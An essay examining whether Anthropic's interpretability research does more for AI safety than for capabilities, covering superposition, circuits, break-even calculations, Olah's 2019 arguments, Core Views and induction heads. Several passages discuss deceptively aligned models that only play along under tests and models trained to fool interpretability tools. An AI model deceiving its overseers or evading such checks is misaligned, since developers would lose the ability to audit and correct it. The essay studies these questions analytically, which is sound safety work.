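# Anthropic's case that its interpretability research does more for AI safety than for AI capabilities

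## What interpretability is, and what "net safety-positive" would require

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has pursued it since its founding. The company presents it as safety research, on the grounds that people who can see how a model reaches its outputs are more likely to catch deception or other unwanted tendencies before they do harm. The same understanding could also help engineers build stronger models faster, as Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in 2019.

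A model's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from whether it behaves as its developers intend. Capability spillover is a gain in capabilities, or in the speed of AI development, that comes from safety research. Such research is net safety-positive if it lowers risk more than the spillover raises it, compared with what would have happened without the research. Whether Anthropic's interpretability work meets that standard depends partly on what the researchers do.

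### A question about Dallas

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, which many layers of computation then update. In each layer, one component moves information between positions in the text and another processes the information at each position. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Training adjusts billions of other numbers, the model's parameters, until the predictions improve. Because engineers don't write the rules the model follows, they can have a working model without knowing how it works.

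*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the problem with the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers Austin. It might have memorised that answer from a similar sentence in its training text, or it might first retrieve Texas and then the capital of Texas. Both processes produce the same answer, so a researcher who sees only inputs and outputs would have to distinguish them by indirect questioning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the model's activations to try to recover the algorithm it has learned.

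### Features and superposition

Researchers look for concepts such as Texas in a model's features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that stands for a concept, and it usually spreads across many neurons, the model's elementary units. Some neurons in early image models responded to cars or to wheels, but most neurons in language models are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires that a feature's activity predict the presence of the concept and that changing this activity change the behaviour associated with the concept.

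The leading explanation for this scattering of concepts is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. In the Anthropic paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how superposition can arise in a network small enough to understand completely. They gave the network five features to store in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

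Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little damage as long as few features are active together. Two independent features that are each present 10% of the time coincide only 1% of the time. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n, so the room for extra features grows very quickly with the size of the space.

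Amodei treats superposition as the established reason language models are so hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues are more careful, and I think they are right to be.

They still consider it a hypothesis in large models, because polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

To pull the features apart, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller piece of machinery that they train on the model's activations. It learns a long dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D the dictionary and z the list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths:

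‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which concepts to find. They, or another AI system, read the passages that activate each direction and give it a label such as "Texas". Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The features found depend on the training settings, and a specific feature can absorb part of a more general one, so the dictionary is not a neutral inventory.

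A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that detects a property in a model's internal activity. A researcher who wants to know whether activations contain information about Texas collects examples that do and don't involve Texas and trains the probe to tell them apart. The researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the model may not use it.

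Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening an internal pattern, and it gives evidence about whether the model uses that pattern. For *Golden Gate Claude*, a 24-hour public demonstration, Anthropic researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the altered model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

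### From features to a circuit

A circuit is a group of connected features or components that carry out a step of the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the circuit behind the Dallas answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with features in place of many of its neurons, and mapped which features drove which others on this one prompt. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the output "Austin".

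The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" pattern with the "California" pattern from a similar question about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. These results are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer, but they do not rule out that it also relies on memorisation. Lindsey and colleagues found that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route.

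The result has held up outside Anthropic's model. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the experiment in the small open model Gemma-3-4B. At the last position in the prompt, "Texas" becomes readable at layer 23 and "Austin" three layers later, and swapping in California at the word "Dallas" again produces Sacramento. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests an automated labelling method on 100 questions of this type, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The method recovered the middle step in 97, and suppressing that step lowered the probability of the correct answer.

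These are favourable cases, though. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, are harder still. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. This limits both the safety benefit and the capability spillover, because engineers must be able to change a circuit reliably before they can reliably improve it.

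### Four routes to stronger models

Interpretability could most directly improve capabilities through new architectures. If researchers learn how a network stores and combines information, they may be able to design one that does it with less computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists more efficient architectures among the possible gains for capabilities. Elhage and colleagues suggested that their toy results might help explain the performance of "mixture of experts" models, a design that developers now use in large systems. Designing for interpretability can also make models less efficient. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that superposition lets a model represent more concepts with limited computing power. An architecture that avoids superposition to be more legible may therefore need more computing power to train.

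A second route is better diagnosis of training. Developers ordinarily track a model's error rate and test scores, from which they can tell that it has failed to learn something, but often not why. Suppose a half-trained model gets the Dallas question wrong. If its activations represent Texas but nothing links Texas to Austin, the developers might add text about state capitals. If Texas is missing, they need text about where cities are. Research on how mechanisms form during training, and on which training data produce a given behaviour, aims to provide this kind of knowledge.

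Interpretability may also help developers repair faults that make a model less useful. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switch this circuit off. Sometimes Claude recognizes a name but has no facts to go with it, and the circuit switches off anyway, so Claude invents an answer. The researchers produced this fault deliberately by activating the "known answer" features, which led Claude to state that Michael Batkin, a person unknown to it, plays chess. A developer who could reliably prevent such misfires would have a more honest model and a better product, so the repair can reasonably count as both safety and capabilities work.

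The last route is wider adoption, which requires no new ideas about how to build models. Amodei says that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot set limits on its errors, and that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments. If interpretability removed these obstacles, an AI company would earn more revenue, which it could spend on computing power and staff for the next model. Amodei presents adoption as a benefit and does not mention that it could fund the next model. The effect is smaller if the company would have gotten much of this money anyway.

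### The break-even test

None of these routes shows by itself that the research is a mistake. Spillover has to be weighed against the harm that the research prevents, and that takes a common unit. Let r be the percentage points of catastrophic risk that the research removes, m the number of months by which it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, and c the percentage points of risk that each lost month adds, for instance because safety researchers and governments have less time to prepare. The research is net positive if

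r > m × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5% (r = 0.5 percentage points), and each month of acceleration raises it by 0.1 points (c = 0.1). The net effect is a 0.4-point drop in risk if the acceleration is one month, but a 0.1-point rise if it is six. The break-even point is r divided by c, which here is five months.

The answer is very sensitive to c. If c were 0.02, another invented value, the same research could bring dangerous AI forward by two years and still be slightly net positive, but if c were 0.5, a single month would cancel the whole benefit. Two people could agree on everything interpretability has discovered and still disagree about whether the research is net positive. Someone who thought that delay mainly helped less careful developers might set c below zero, and acceleration would then count in favour of the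 research. That position would fit poorly with Amodei's essay, in which he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence and wants more time for interpretability.

Only effects that would not have happened anyway count toward r and m. If another laboratory would have found the same architectural improvement two months later, publishing it first saved at most two months. If ordinary testing would have exposed a dangerous tendency, finding it through interpretability does not add to r. If the researchers would otherwise have done different safety work, the benefit of that work must be subtracted from r.

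Much of the hoped-for value of r comes from alignment audits, which investigate a model for hidden goals, deception or other unwanted tendencies, usually before release. Interpretability is most valuable there as an independent check, meaning a test the model has not been trained to pass. Developers who train directly against what their tools reveal may fix a fault but weaken the check. An audit can also lower r by giving false assurance, if a clean result leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

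The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It gives every month the same value, although a month just before dangerous systems arrive may be worth far more than one several years earlier. It also treats r and m as separate, although acceleration leaves less time for interpretability research. If the tools need five more years to become reliable and dangerous AI arrives in four, much of the expected r is never achieved.

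Anthropic's two main documents on the subject contain no such calculation and give no figures for r, m or c. "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) discusses acceleration only for safety research in general, and Amodei's essay does not discuss acceleration.

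## How the case was first made, 2019 to March 2023

The case for interpretability as safety research is older than Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* set it out in November 2019, when Olah led a team called Clarity at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Hubinger published it on an online forum for AI safety researchers and warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views, written after long conversations with him. Olah commented that the post was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He credited many of the ideas to his colleagues and to the researchers around *Distill*, a journal he had founded. Readers can fairly treat the post as Olah's position in 2019, though the wording is Hubinger's.

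### Four benefits

Olah named four ways in which interpretability could make advanced AI safer, and Hubinger lists them in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers would examine what a model had learned before releasing it. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and train another. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. The Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to work out the alteration from the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it got wrong.

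Olah also hoped that interpretability would make model design more deliberate. Researchers in 2019 mostly improved their models by trying many techniques and keeping whatever raised the test scores. If they instead learned why a model worked, they could choose their changes accordingly, and they should also be able to tell how it might fail. Olah expected norms to change as well. Not understanding models seems normal when nobody understands any of them, but he expected the unexplained parts to look alarming once some developers could explain part of what their models do.

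Interpretability would also let developers train a model with feedback on how it reached an answer, as well as on the answer itself. "Building Blocks of Interpretability", an earlier paper by Olah and coauthors, had already warned that a model trained to look right when examined with a particular tool may learn to fool that tool. Using a tool in training could therefore make it less reliable for auditing.

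The last benefit, and the one Olah thought least likely to happen, is "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict data, never let it act, and study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. Hubinger's example is a tool for extracting what Google Translate has learned about language, instead of using its translations. Olah accepted that such systems would probably lose out commercially to agents, which are AI systems that take actions. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, checked the idea against the board game Go. People had already changed how they played because of strong open-source programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, but Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program.

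All four benefits require tools that work on powerful models, and many safety researchers doubted that such tools were possible. Olah thought that researchers could translate a whole network into code that people can read, though the code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He also theorized that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and represent muddled versions instead. He expected concepts to become clearer as models grew more capable, until about human level, and then to become increasingly alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker predecessor.

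Filan thought this evidence weak. In his view, a network may use concepts that seem close to human ones, but it is hard to reason about them with confidence until someone knows how the network builds them. He added that neuroscientists struggle to recover even human concepts from human brains. Part of Olah's answer to such doubts was that nobody in 2013 had expected as much progress on image models as researchers had since made.

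### The two-case argument

Hubinger answered the question "Doesn't this speed up capabilities?" by saying that it probably does. Olah agreed that this was partly bad, but was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the bad.

The argument behind the bet has two cases, depending on whether deliberate design outperforms automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best performers. If deliberate design does better, AI development speeds up, but the field also moves to building models that it understands, which Olah expected to help safety significantly. If automated methods do better, interpretability doesn't help anyone design better models, so it neither speeds up development nor offers a safer way to build models, but it can still be used for auditing.

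The break-even test makes it easier to see how much this establishes. Let p be the chance that deliberate design wins, r₁ the risk that it would then remove, and m₁ the number of months by which it would bring dangerous AI forward. As before, c is the risk that each lost month adds. Let r₂ be the risk that auditing removes in either case. The expected reduction in risk is

r₂ + p(r₁ − m₁ × c)

The sign of the bracket does not depend on p. If a shift to deliberate design is worth the time lost, any chance of the shift counts in favour of the research. If it is not, a higher chance makes matters worse. The argument therefore ties the acceleration to a benefit but cannot show that the benefit is larger. Olah expects it to be, and Hubinger gives no estimate.

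The two cases are not exhaustive either. Interpretability could fail to replace trial and error and still make it more efficient, by helping researchers choose what to try next. Developers would then finish sooner while building models in much the same way as before. If this happens with probability q and saves m₂ months, the formula becomes

r₂ + p(r₁ − m₁ × c) − q × m₂ × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deliberate design has a 10% chance of winning, and that it would remove 1 percentage point of risk while bringing dangerous AI forward by six months. Suppose also that each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points of risk. Deliberate design then has an expected benefit of 0.1 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.04 points. If there is a 60% chance that interpretability merely saves developers a month of trial and error, that adds an expected 0.6 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.06 points of risk. Auditing has to remove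 0.02 points for the research to break even. That is a small amount, and Olah could well be right that audits will remove more. But the research now needs the audits to be a net benefit, whereas in the two-case version it was a net benefit without them.

Olah gave a partial answer in the comments under the post. He thought existing methods of designing models were so far ahead that interpretability needed a lot of progress before it could compete with them. He therefore expected significant returns from interpretability before it accelerated capabilities, and thought there had already been some. His best candidate for a capabilities success was a study of the checkerboard patterns that neural networks leave in the images they generate, but he noted that the work improved benchmark scores less than it helped the model do what its designers intended. He conceded that if interpretability already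 seemed to be speeding up capabilities, he would be "a bit more cautious about this type of argumentation". His 2019 argument therefore depended on interpretability lagging behind other design methods, which could change as its tools improved.

A commenter called Raemon proposed a further case, in which AI systems can reach general intelligence only if people understand them moderately well, but that much understanding is not enough to make them safe. Some understanding would then be worse than none. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could presumably do it too, if more slowly. He saw many routes to AGI and thought interpretability opened up some safer ones. These might be shorter, but if developers were going to take the shortest route regardless, he thought it was good for that route to be a safer one.

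Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, found Olah's argument more straightforward than Raemon's worry, which he thought was overly clever. In nearly every branch of engineering, he wrote, people build useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. He accepted that there could be a dangerous middle zone of partial understanding, but said that believing in it takes a more complicated model of the world and more assumptions about where the field currently stands. He added that if the zone exists, researchers have to cross it to reach safe AI, so the sensible plan would be to race through it or work in secret until they were past it.

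Shah's point is a decent reason to start out in favour of understanding, but it does not settle the net effect, because making models more "useful" has to be weighed against making them more likely to "do what you want". A more useful model attracts investment and speeds up the development of its successors, even if it is only slightly more likely to behave as intended.

### Understanding a model and understanding a design

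Steven Byrnes, also commenting on the post, thought the discussion had conflated two kinds of understanding. One is knowing what a particular trained model's parameters and activations do, and the other is knowing why a given architecture, learning algorithm or training setting is a good choice for a task. He considered knowledge of trained models great for safety, but thought knowledge of design choices does a lot for capabilities and little for safety.

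Byrnes also expected the field to come to understand design choices by default, since researchers who understood them would outcompete those who relied on automated search. He thought understanding trained models might never become a priority unless people like Olah kept pushing for it. If he was right on both counts, interpretability looks very good on the break-even test, because it adds safety knowledge that nobody else would supply and little design knowledge that the field wouldn't have gained anyway.

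Olah accepted the distinction but thought that understanding trained models could well lead to understanding designs. He wrote that a typical experiment gives a researcher only one or two bits of feedback (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), because it shows only whether the model's error went up or down compared with a baseline. Picking the best of 1,000 possible changes takes about 10 bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which means at least five experiments at two bits each, and in practice many more. Olah thought each experiment might give orders of magnitude more meaningful feedback if researchers could look inside the resulting model and see what had changed.

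His example came from InceptionV1, where the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. Someone who wanted the model to handle curvature better might add neurons there. The two-case argument leaves out this middle case, in which a researcher has a better idea of where to make the next change but doesn't adopt a new philosophy of design.

But Olah immediately added that his team had spent a lot of time studying the network to arrive at that one tentative suggestion, while someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks, and gotten much better results.

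In 2019, understanding models could in principle help researchers make them stronger, but in practice it worked far less well than other methods. Olah also described pressure on researchers to make it work. The year before, he had interviewed machine learning researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted it to give them concrete steps for improving their models. Olah concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do this, and that it would also start to help capabilities then.

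Olah wanted to persuade the field to try to understand its models, and Hubinger describes the field he hoped for as one where researchers build better models mainly by using interpretability tools. If the interviews were representative, researchers would adopt the tools because they improved performance. The safety benefit would then reach most laboratories through the acceleration of capabilities, and it would be very hard to have one without the other. Researchers who only wanted a higher score might also stop looking once they had it, without checking what else the model had learned.

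### Three scenarios and a "big, risky bet"

Olah was pursuing the same research at Anthropic by the time of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. On 8 March 2023, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, which made interpretability part of a wider strategy. The document starts from uncertainty about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and divides the possibilities into three scenarios.

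In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic does not assume any one of the three and describes a portfolio of research meant to be useful across them. It warns that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic one until they have enough evidence that they are not.

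Anthropic gives interpretability two roles in this portfolio. In the harder intermediate scenarios, it thinks that success at mechanistic interpretability may be its best bet. The other role is to tell the best scenarios from the worst. If Anthropic's other research produces models that behave well on even very hard tests, those models might really be safe, or they might be "deceptively aligned", meaning that they are only playing along. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to distinguish these cases with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability".

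Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that both kinds pass every behavioural test. Passing the tests doesn't change these odds. Now suppose an interpretability tool flags 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the tool flags the model, the probability of deception rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, which is still far too high for a developer to release a powerful model. The tool would have to flag more than 99% of deceptive models to bring that probability down to 1%.

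An imperfect tool is therefore much better at detecting danger in a model than at showing that the model is safe. Anthropic hopes eventually to do both, through something like a code review in which auditors either find the unsafe parts of a model or provide strong guarantees that it is safe. It calls the project "a big, risky bet" and cites modest early results: circuits in image models, some success with small language models, and a mechanism behind much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. It also says it will change direction if other work looks more promising.

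In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, Olah wrote that Anthropic had no official probabilities for the three scenarios, but that its staff on average considered them roughly equally likely. He called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

Another participant objected that the parts of such a portfolio work against each other. If safety is easy, training ever larger models is fine. If it is nearly impossible, training them is very dangerous, and a company that gives weight to every scenario can always find one that justifies carrying on. The objection was aimed at Anthropic's frontier models, but it applies to interpretability too. The research is meant to be most valuable in the worlds where good behaviour is misleading, but losing a month to acceleration probably also does the most harm in those worlds. In the easy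 worlds, the research has little catastrophic risk to remove, and acceleration does little harm. Averaging over the scenarios without saying how r and c vary between them hides this relationship.

### Sorting research by its purpose

Anthropic divides its research into three categories. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at any sort of task, for instance by making language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science", which includes mechanistic interpretability, is the study of whether those methods really work and whether they will keep working on more capable systems. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities to a blue team that builds defences, and alignment science to a red team that looks for holes in them.

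The company generally does not publish its capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. It states no such rule for the alignment categories.

This scheme classifies projects by their purpose, so it doesn't show how often their results spill over into capabilities. Suppose an interpretability team discovers something about how networks store information, and an engineer uses it to build a more efficient language model. The discovery would count as alignment science and the application, by Anthropic's own definition, as capabilities. Byrnes's distinction is more helpful here because it is based on the kind of knowledge a project produces, though Olah's reply shows how easily one kind can turn into the other.

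Anthropic comes closest to the problem when it defends reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. The technique makes models less likely to produce harmful output and also much more pleasant to use, so safety researchers had long argued about whether it "really" was safety research. Anthropic believes it was, and gives three reasons. First, RLHF was necessary for later safety methods, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training according to written principles. Second, alignment techniques of this kind make models more honest and easier to correct, and so more useful as assistants in safety research. Third, by showing that safety work can make a model more valuable, Anthropic may encourage other developers to invest in such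 work.

One could defend interpretability in the same way. A circuit that explains why a model invents facts may give later auditors a starting point, and a company that can sell better-understood models has a reason to pay for understanding them. Anthropic does not make this comparison. It discusses the economic value of RLHF and similar methods, but not any economic value that interpretability might have.

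The comparison also would not settle whether the research is net positive for safety. Anthropic's three reasons explain how RLHF contributed to safety, but not how much sooner it made language models commercially attractive or how much harm that did. Research can be safety research in every reasonable sense and still speed up AI development by more than its safety benefits justify. The third reason itself implies a drawback, because a method that persuades developers to invest by making models more valuable also makes building models more profitable. Using RLHF as a precedent for interpretability would require knowing whether RLHF's benefits outweighed its harms, which Anthropic does not try to calculate.

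### Where Anthropic warns about acceleration

In a passage about large models, Anthropic warns that safety research can speed up dangerous AI. It argues there that some of the most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level, that certain safety methods only work on large models, and that researchers need to see how safety properties change with scale. If so, a safety-minded organisation needs access to frontier models. Anthropic then describes a difficult trade-off. It must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from hastening the deployment of dangerous technology, but if it is too cautious, the most careful researchers will only study systems far behind the frontier.

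The passage doesn't mention interpretability. Anthropic is worried about what happens when a safety organisation has to build, fund and deploy powerful models in order to study them, a risk that would exist even if the research taught nobody anything. Interpretability can also speed up AI development through the knowledge it produces. Researchers can gain some of that knowledge from very small models, such as Elhage and colleagues' toy network, so a company that avoided frontier models altogether could still publish something that helped others build them.

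Anthropic did consider the hazards of particular lines of research. Its researchers planned to deliberately train harmful tendencies such as deception into small models to study them safely. Anthropic notes that this work carries obvious risks if anyone does it on more capable models, and states that it does not plan to use models capable of serious harm. It gives no similar warning in its account of interpretability a few paragraphs earlier.

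In the optimistic scenario, the document even presents speed as a benefit. Anthropic expects its alignment work to hasten useful applications of advanced AI, which makes sense if catastrophe is unlikely. The document does not repeat the 2019 statement that interpretability probably speeds up capabilities, and it gives no reason to think that the benefits outweigh that effect. It argues that the research is valuable and raises a general concern about acceleration, but never applies that concern to the research.

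### What Olah added about publication

Almost at once, a reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested that perhaps more interpretability research should stay private, citing a new architecture whose designers had credited such work as an inspiration. The same reader noticed a tension in how Anthropic treated RLHF. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before deploying it. Because much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF and related methods, Anthropic seemed to have held back results of alignment research for fear of side effects, even though its stated general rule against publication covered only capabilities research.

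Olah replied that Anthropic considers each release case by case, "weighing expected safety benefit against capabilities/acceleratory risk", and does not regard any whole research area as safe to publish. Difficult cases go through a formal "infohazard" review. (An infohazard is information that may do harm if it spreads.) He wrote the reply between 8 and 16 March 2023, since it is quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, a LessWrong question posted on 16 March.

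Olah is in effect describing the break-even test, applied to one publication at a time. The test covers interpretability, since the question was about interpretability and he exempted no area. His reply therefore comes much closer to weighing benefits against harms than anything in *Core Views*, but it describes only a procedure. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe to publish, so he gave no criteria and no example of a paper the company had delayed or withheld. The person who quoted him a few days later remarked that the policy did not seem very public.

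There may be good reasons for this. A detailed list of dangerous findings would itself be dangerous, and a company can hardly say which result it is suppressing and why. But without those details, outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

A publication review also controls only what people outside the company learn. If Anthropic's interpretability researchers find a way to make training more efficient, the company can keep it from competitors and use it to build the next Claude. Withholding the result limits how much the rest of the industry gains, but it may give Anthropic a larger advantage. Olah's comment does not address what Anthropic's own engineers may do with such findings.

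### Incentives

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher and designer, found the document "awfully unpersuasive on AI risk". In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a public note last updated on 7 April 2023, he objected that Anthropic never discusses anyone's incentives. He argued that the organisation and its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that if Anthropic meant to resist that pressure, it needed to explain at length why it would succeed. He also asked how its actions would affect other laboratories, and whether they would pay any attention to the safety work it published. He was very interested in the interpretability results but doubted, given the pace so far, that they would help much in time.

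Anthropic's best reply in the text is a promise to constrain itself. The company writes that concerns about acceleration shape its corporate governance, hiring, deployment, security and partnerships. It also plans to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they can meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. This is the right kind of answer, because a binding commitment holds even if the company's employees would gain by breaking it. But in March 2023 the commitments were still plans. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critical post, argues that Anthropic went on to behave much like any other company at the frontier.

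Anthropic could also point to its decision to hold Claude back in 2022. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion gave it credit for not releasing a chatbot before OpenAI did. Others were less sure that this had slowed anyone down. One thought it about 30% likely that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter acknowledged that this was a guess, but it illustrates why Matuschak wanted to hear more about other laboratories, since rivals can react just to knowing that something is possible.

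Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, answered Matuschak's question about governments more fully in a comment on the same LessWrong post. He explained that he had left policy out because the post was already long. His team briefed policymakers on how AI systems improve with scale, pressed for better ways of measuring their safety, and answered officials' questions, sometimes with information unfavourable to Anthropic. This work matters for interpretability because evidence that a model is deceptive prevents harm only if someone with the power to act on it believes it. Clark's answer does not address the financial incentives.

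Those incentives matter for the bet Olah described in 2019, because someone has to judge whether a finding removes more risk than it adds. Under the procedure he outlined in 2023, Anthropic makes that judgement, and it also profits when a finding improves its models. Anthropic promised outside evaluations of its models, but not of whether interpretability research had helped it build them sooner.

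## Did published interpretability work speed up AI? The dispute of 2022 to 2024

In 2019, Olah's best example of interpretability improving a model was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images. By early 2023, critics had a better example in a new rival to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models. Other researchers had designed the rival by drawing on Anthropic's explanation of one way language models pick up patterns from the text in front of them.

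### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head scores the earlier positions for relevance and copies information mainly from those that score highest. An induction head uses this process to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

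Suppose a story has introduced someone called Ada Krol, and the model has just read "Ada" for the second time. (Treat each name as one token.) Two heads work together to predict "Krol". The first, in an earlier layer, has already recorded at the position of "Krol" that the previous token was "Ada". The second, the induction head, finds the position with that record and copies "Krol" forward, which makes the model more likely to output "Krol" next. In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the two heads make B more likely when A comes up again.

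A model with a single layer cannot form an induction head because the two heads have to be in different layers. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. To check that a head was following the rule and not reproducing common phrases, the researchers used repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted it as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made that token more likely.

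The paper's larger claim is about in-context learning, which users rely on whenever they put a few worked examples in a prompt and expect the model to carry on in the same way. Olsson and colleagues measured it more broadly, as the improvement in a model's predictions over the course of a text. Their score, averaged over many texts, is

loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A score of −0.4, for example, means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

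Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They analysed 34 models during training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they switched off an attention head. In models with at least two layers, most of the in-context learning ability appeared abruptly, early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Besides copying, some of the heads matched words that were similar but not identical, which would let them help translate a sentence word by word.

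Olsson and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and indirect. They considered it strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational for large models, where some other change at the same point in training could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. They were more confident that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models than that these heads account for most of it.

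"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave safety reasons for the study. A model that learns from its context is harder to predict after a long context, and dangerous behaviour might emerge abruptly during training. But the paper also traced a valuable ability to a simple mechanism, which gave the designers of other architectures something specific to aim for.

### How H3 used the result

Attention is expensive for long texts because every position has to be compared with every earlier one. The cost of processing n tokens therefore grows with n². A state space model avoids the comparisons by keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

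xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

yₜ = C xₜ

Here uₜ is the input at position t, xₜ is the state, and yₜ is the output. A controls how the old state fades, B what enters it, and C what the model reads out. If A, B and C are the same at every position, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

yₜ = CB uₜ + CAB uₜ₋₁ + CA²B uₜ₋₂ + …

The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes these sums for a text of n tokens in a number of steps that grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 multiplies the computation needed for attention by 4, but for the state space model by only about 2.2.

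The weakness is that each weight depends only on how far back an input was, not on what it was. Such a model can easily repeat whatever came five tokens ago, but to find "Krol" it needs to look up what followed "Ada", wherever "Ada" appeared.

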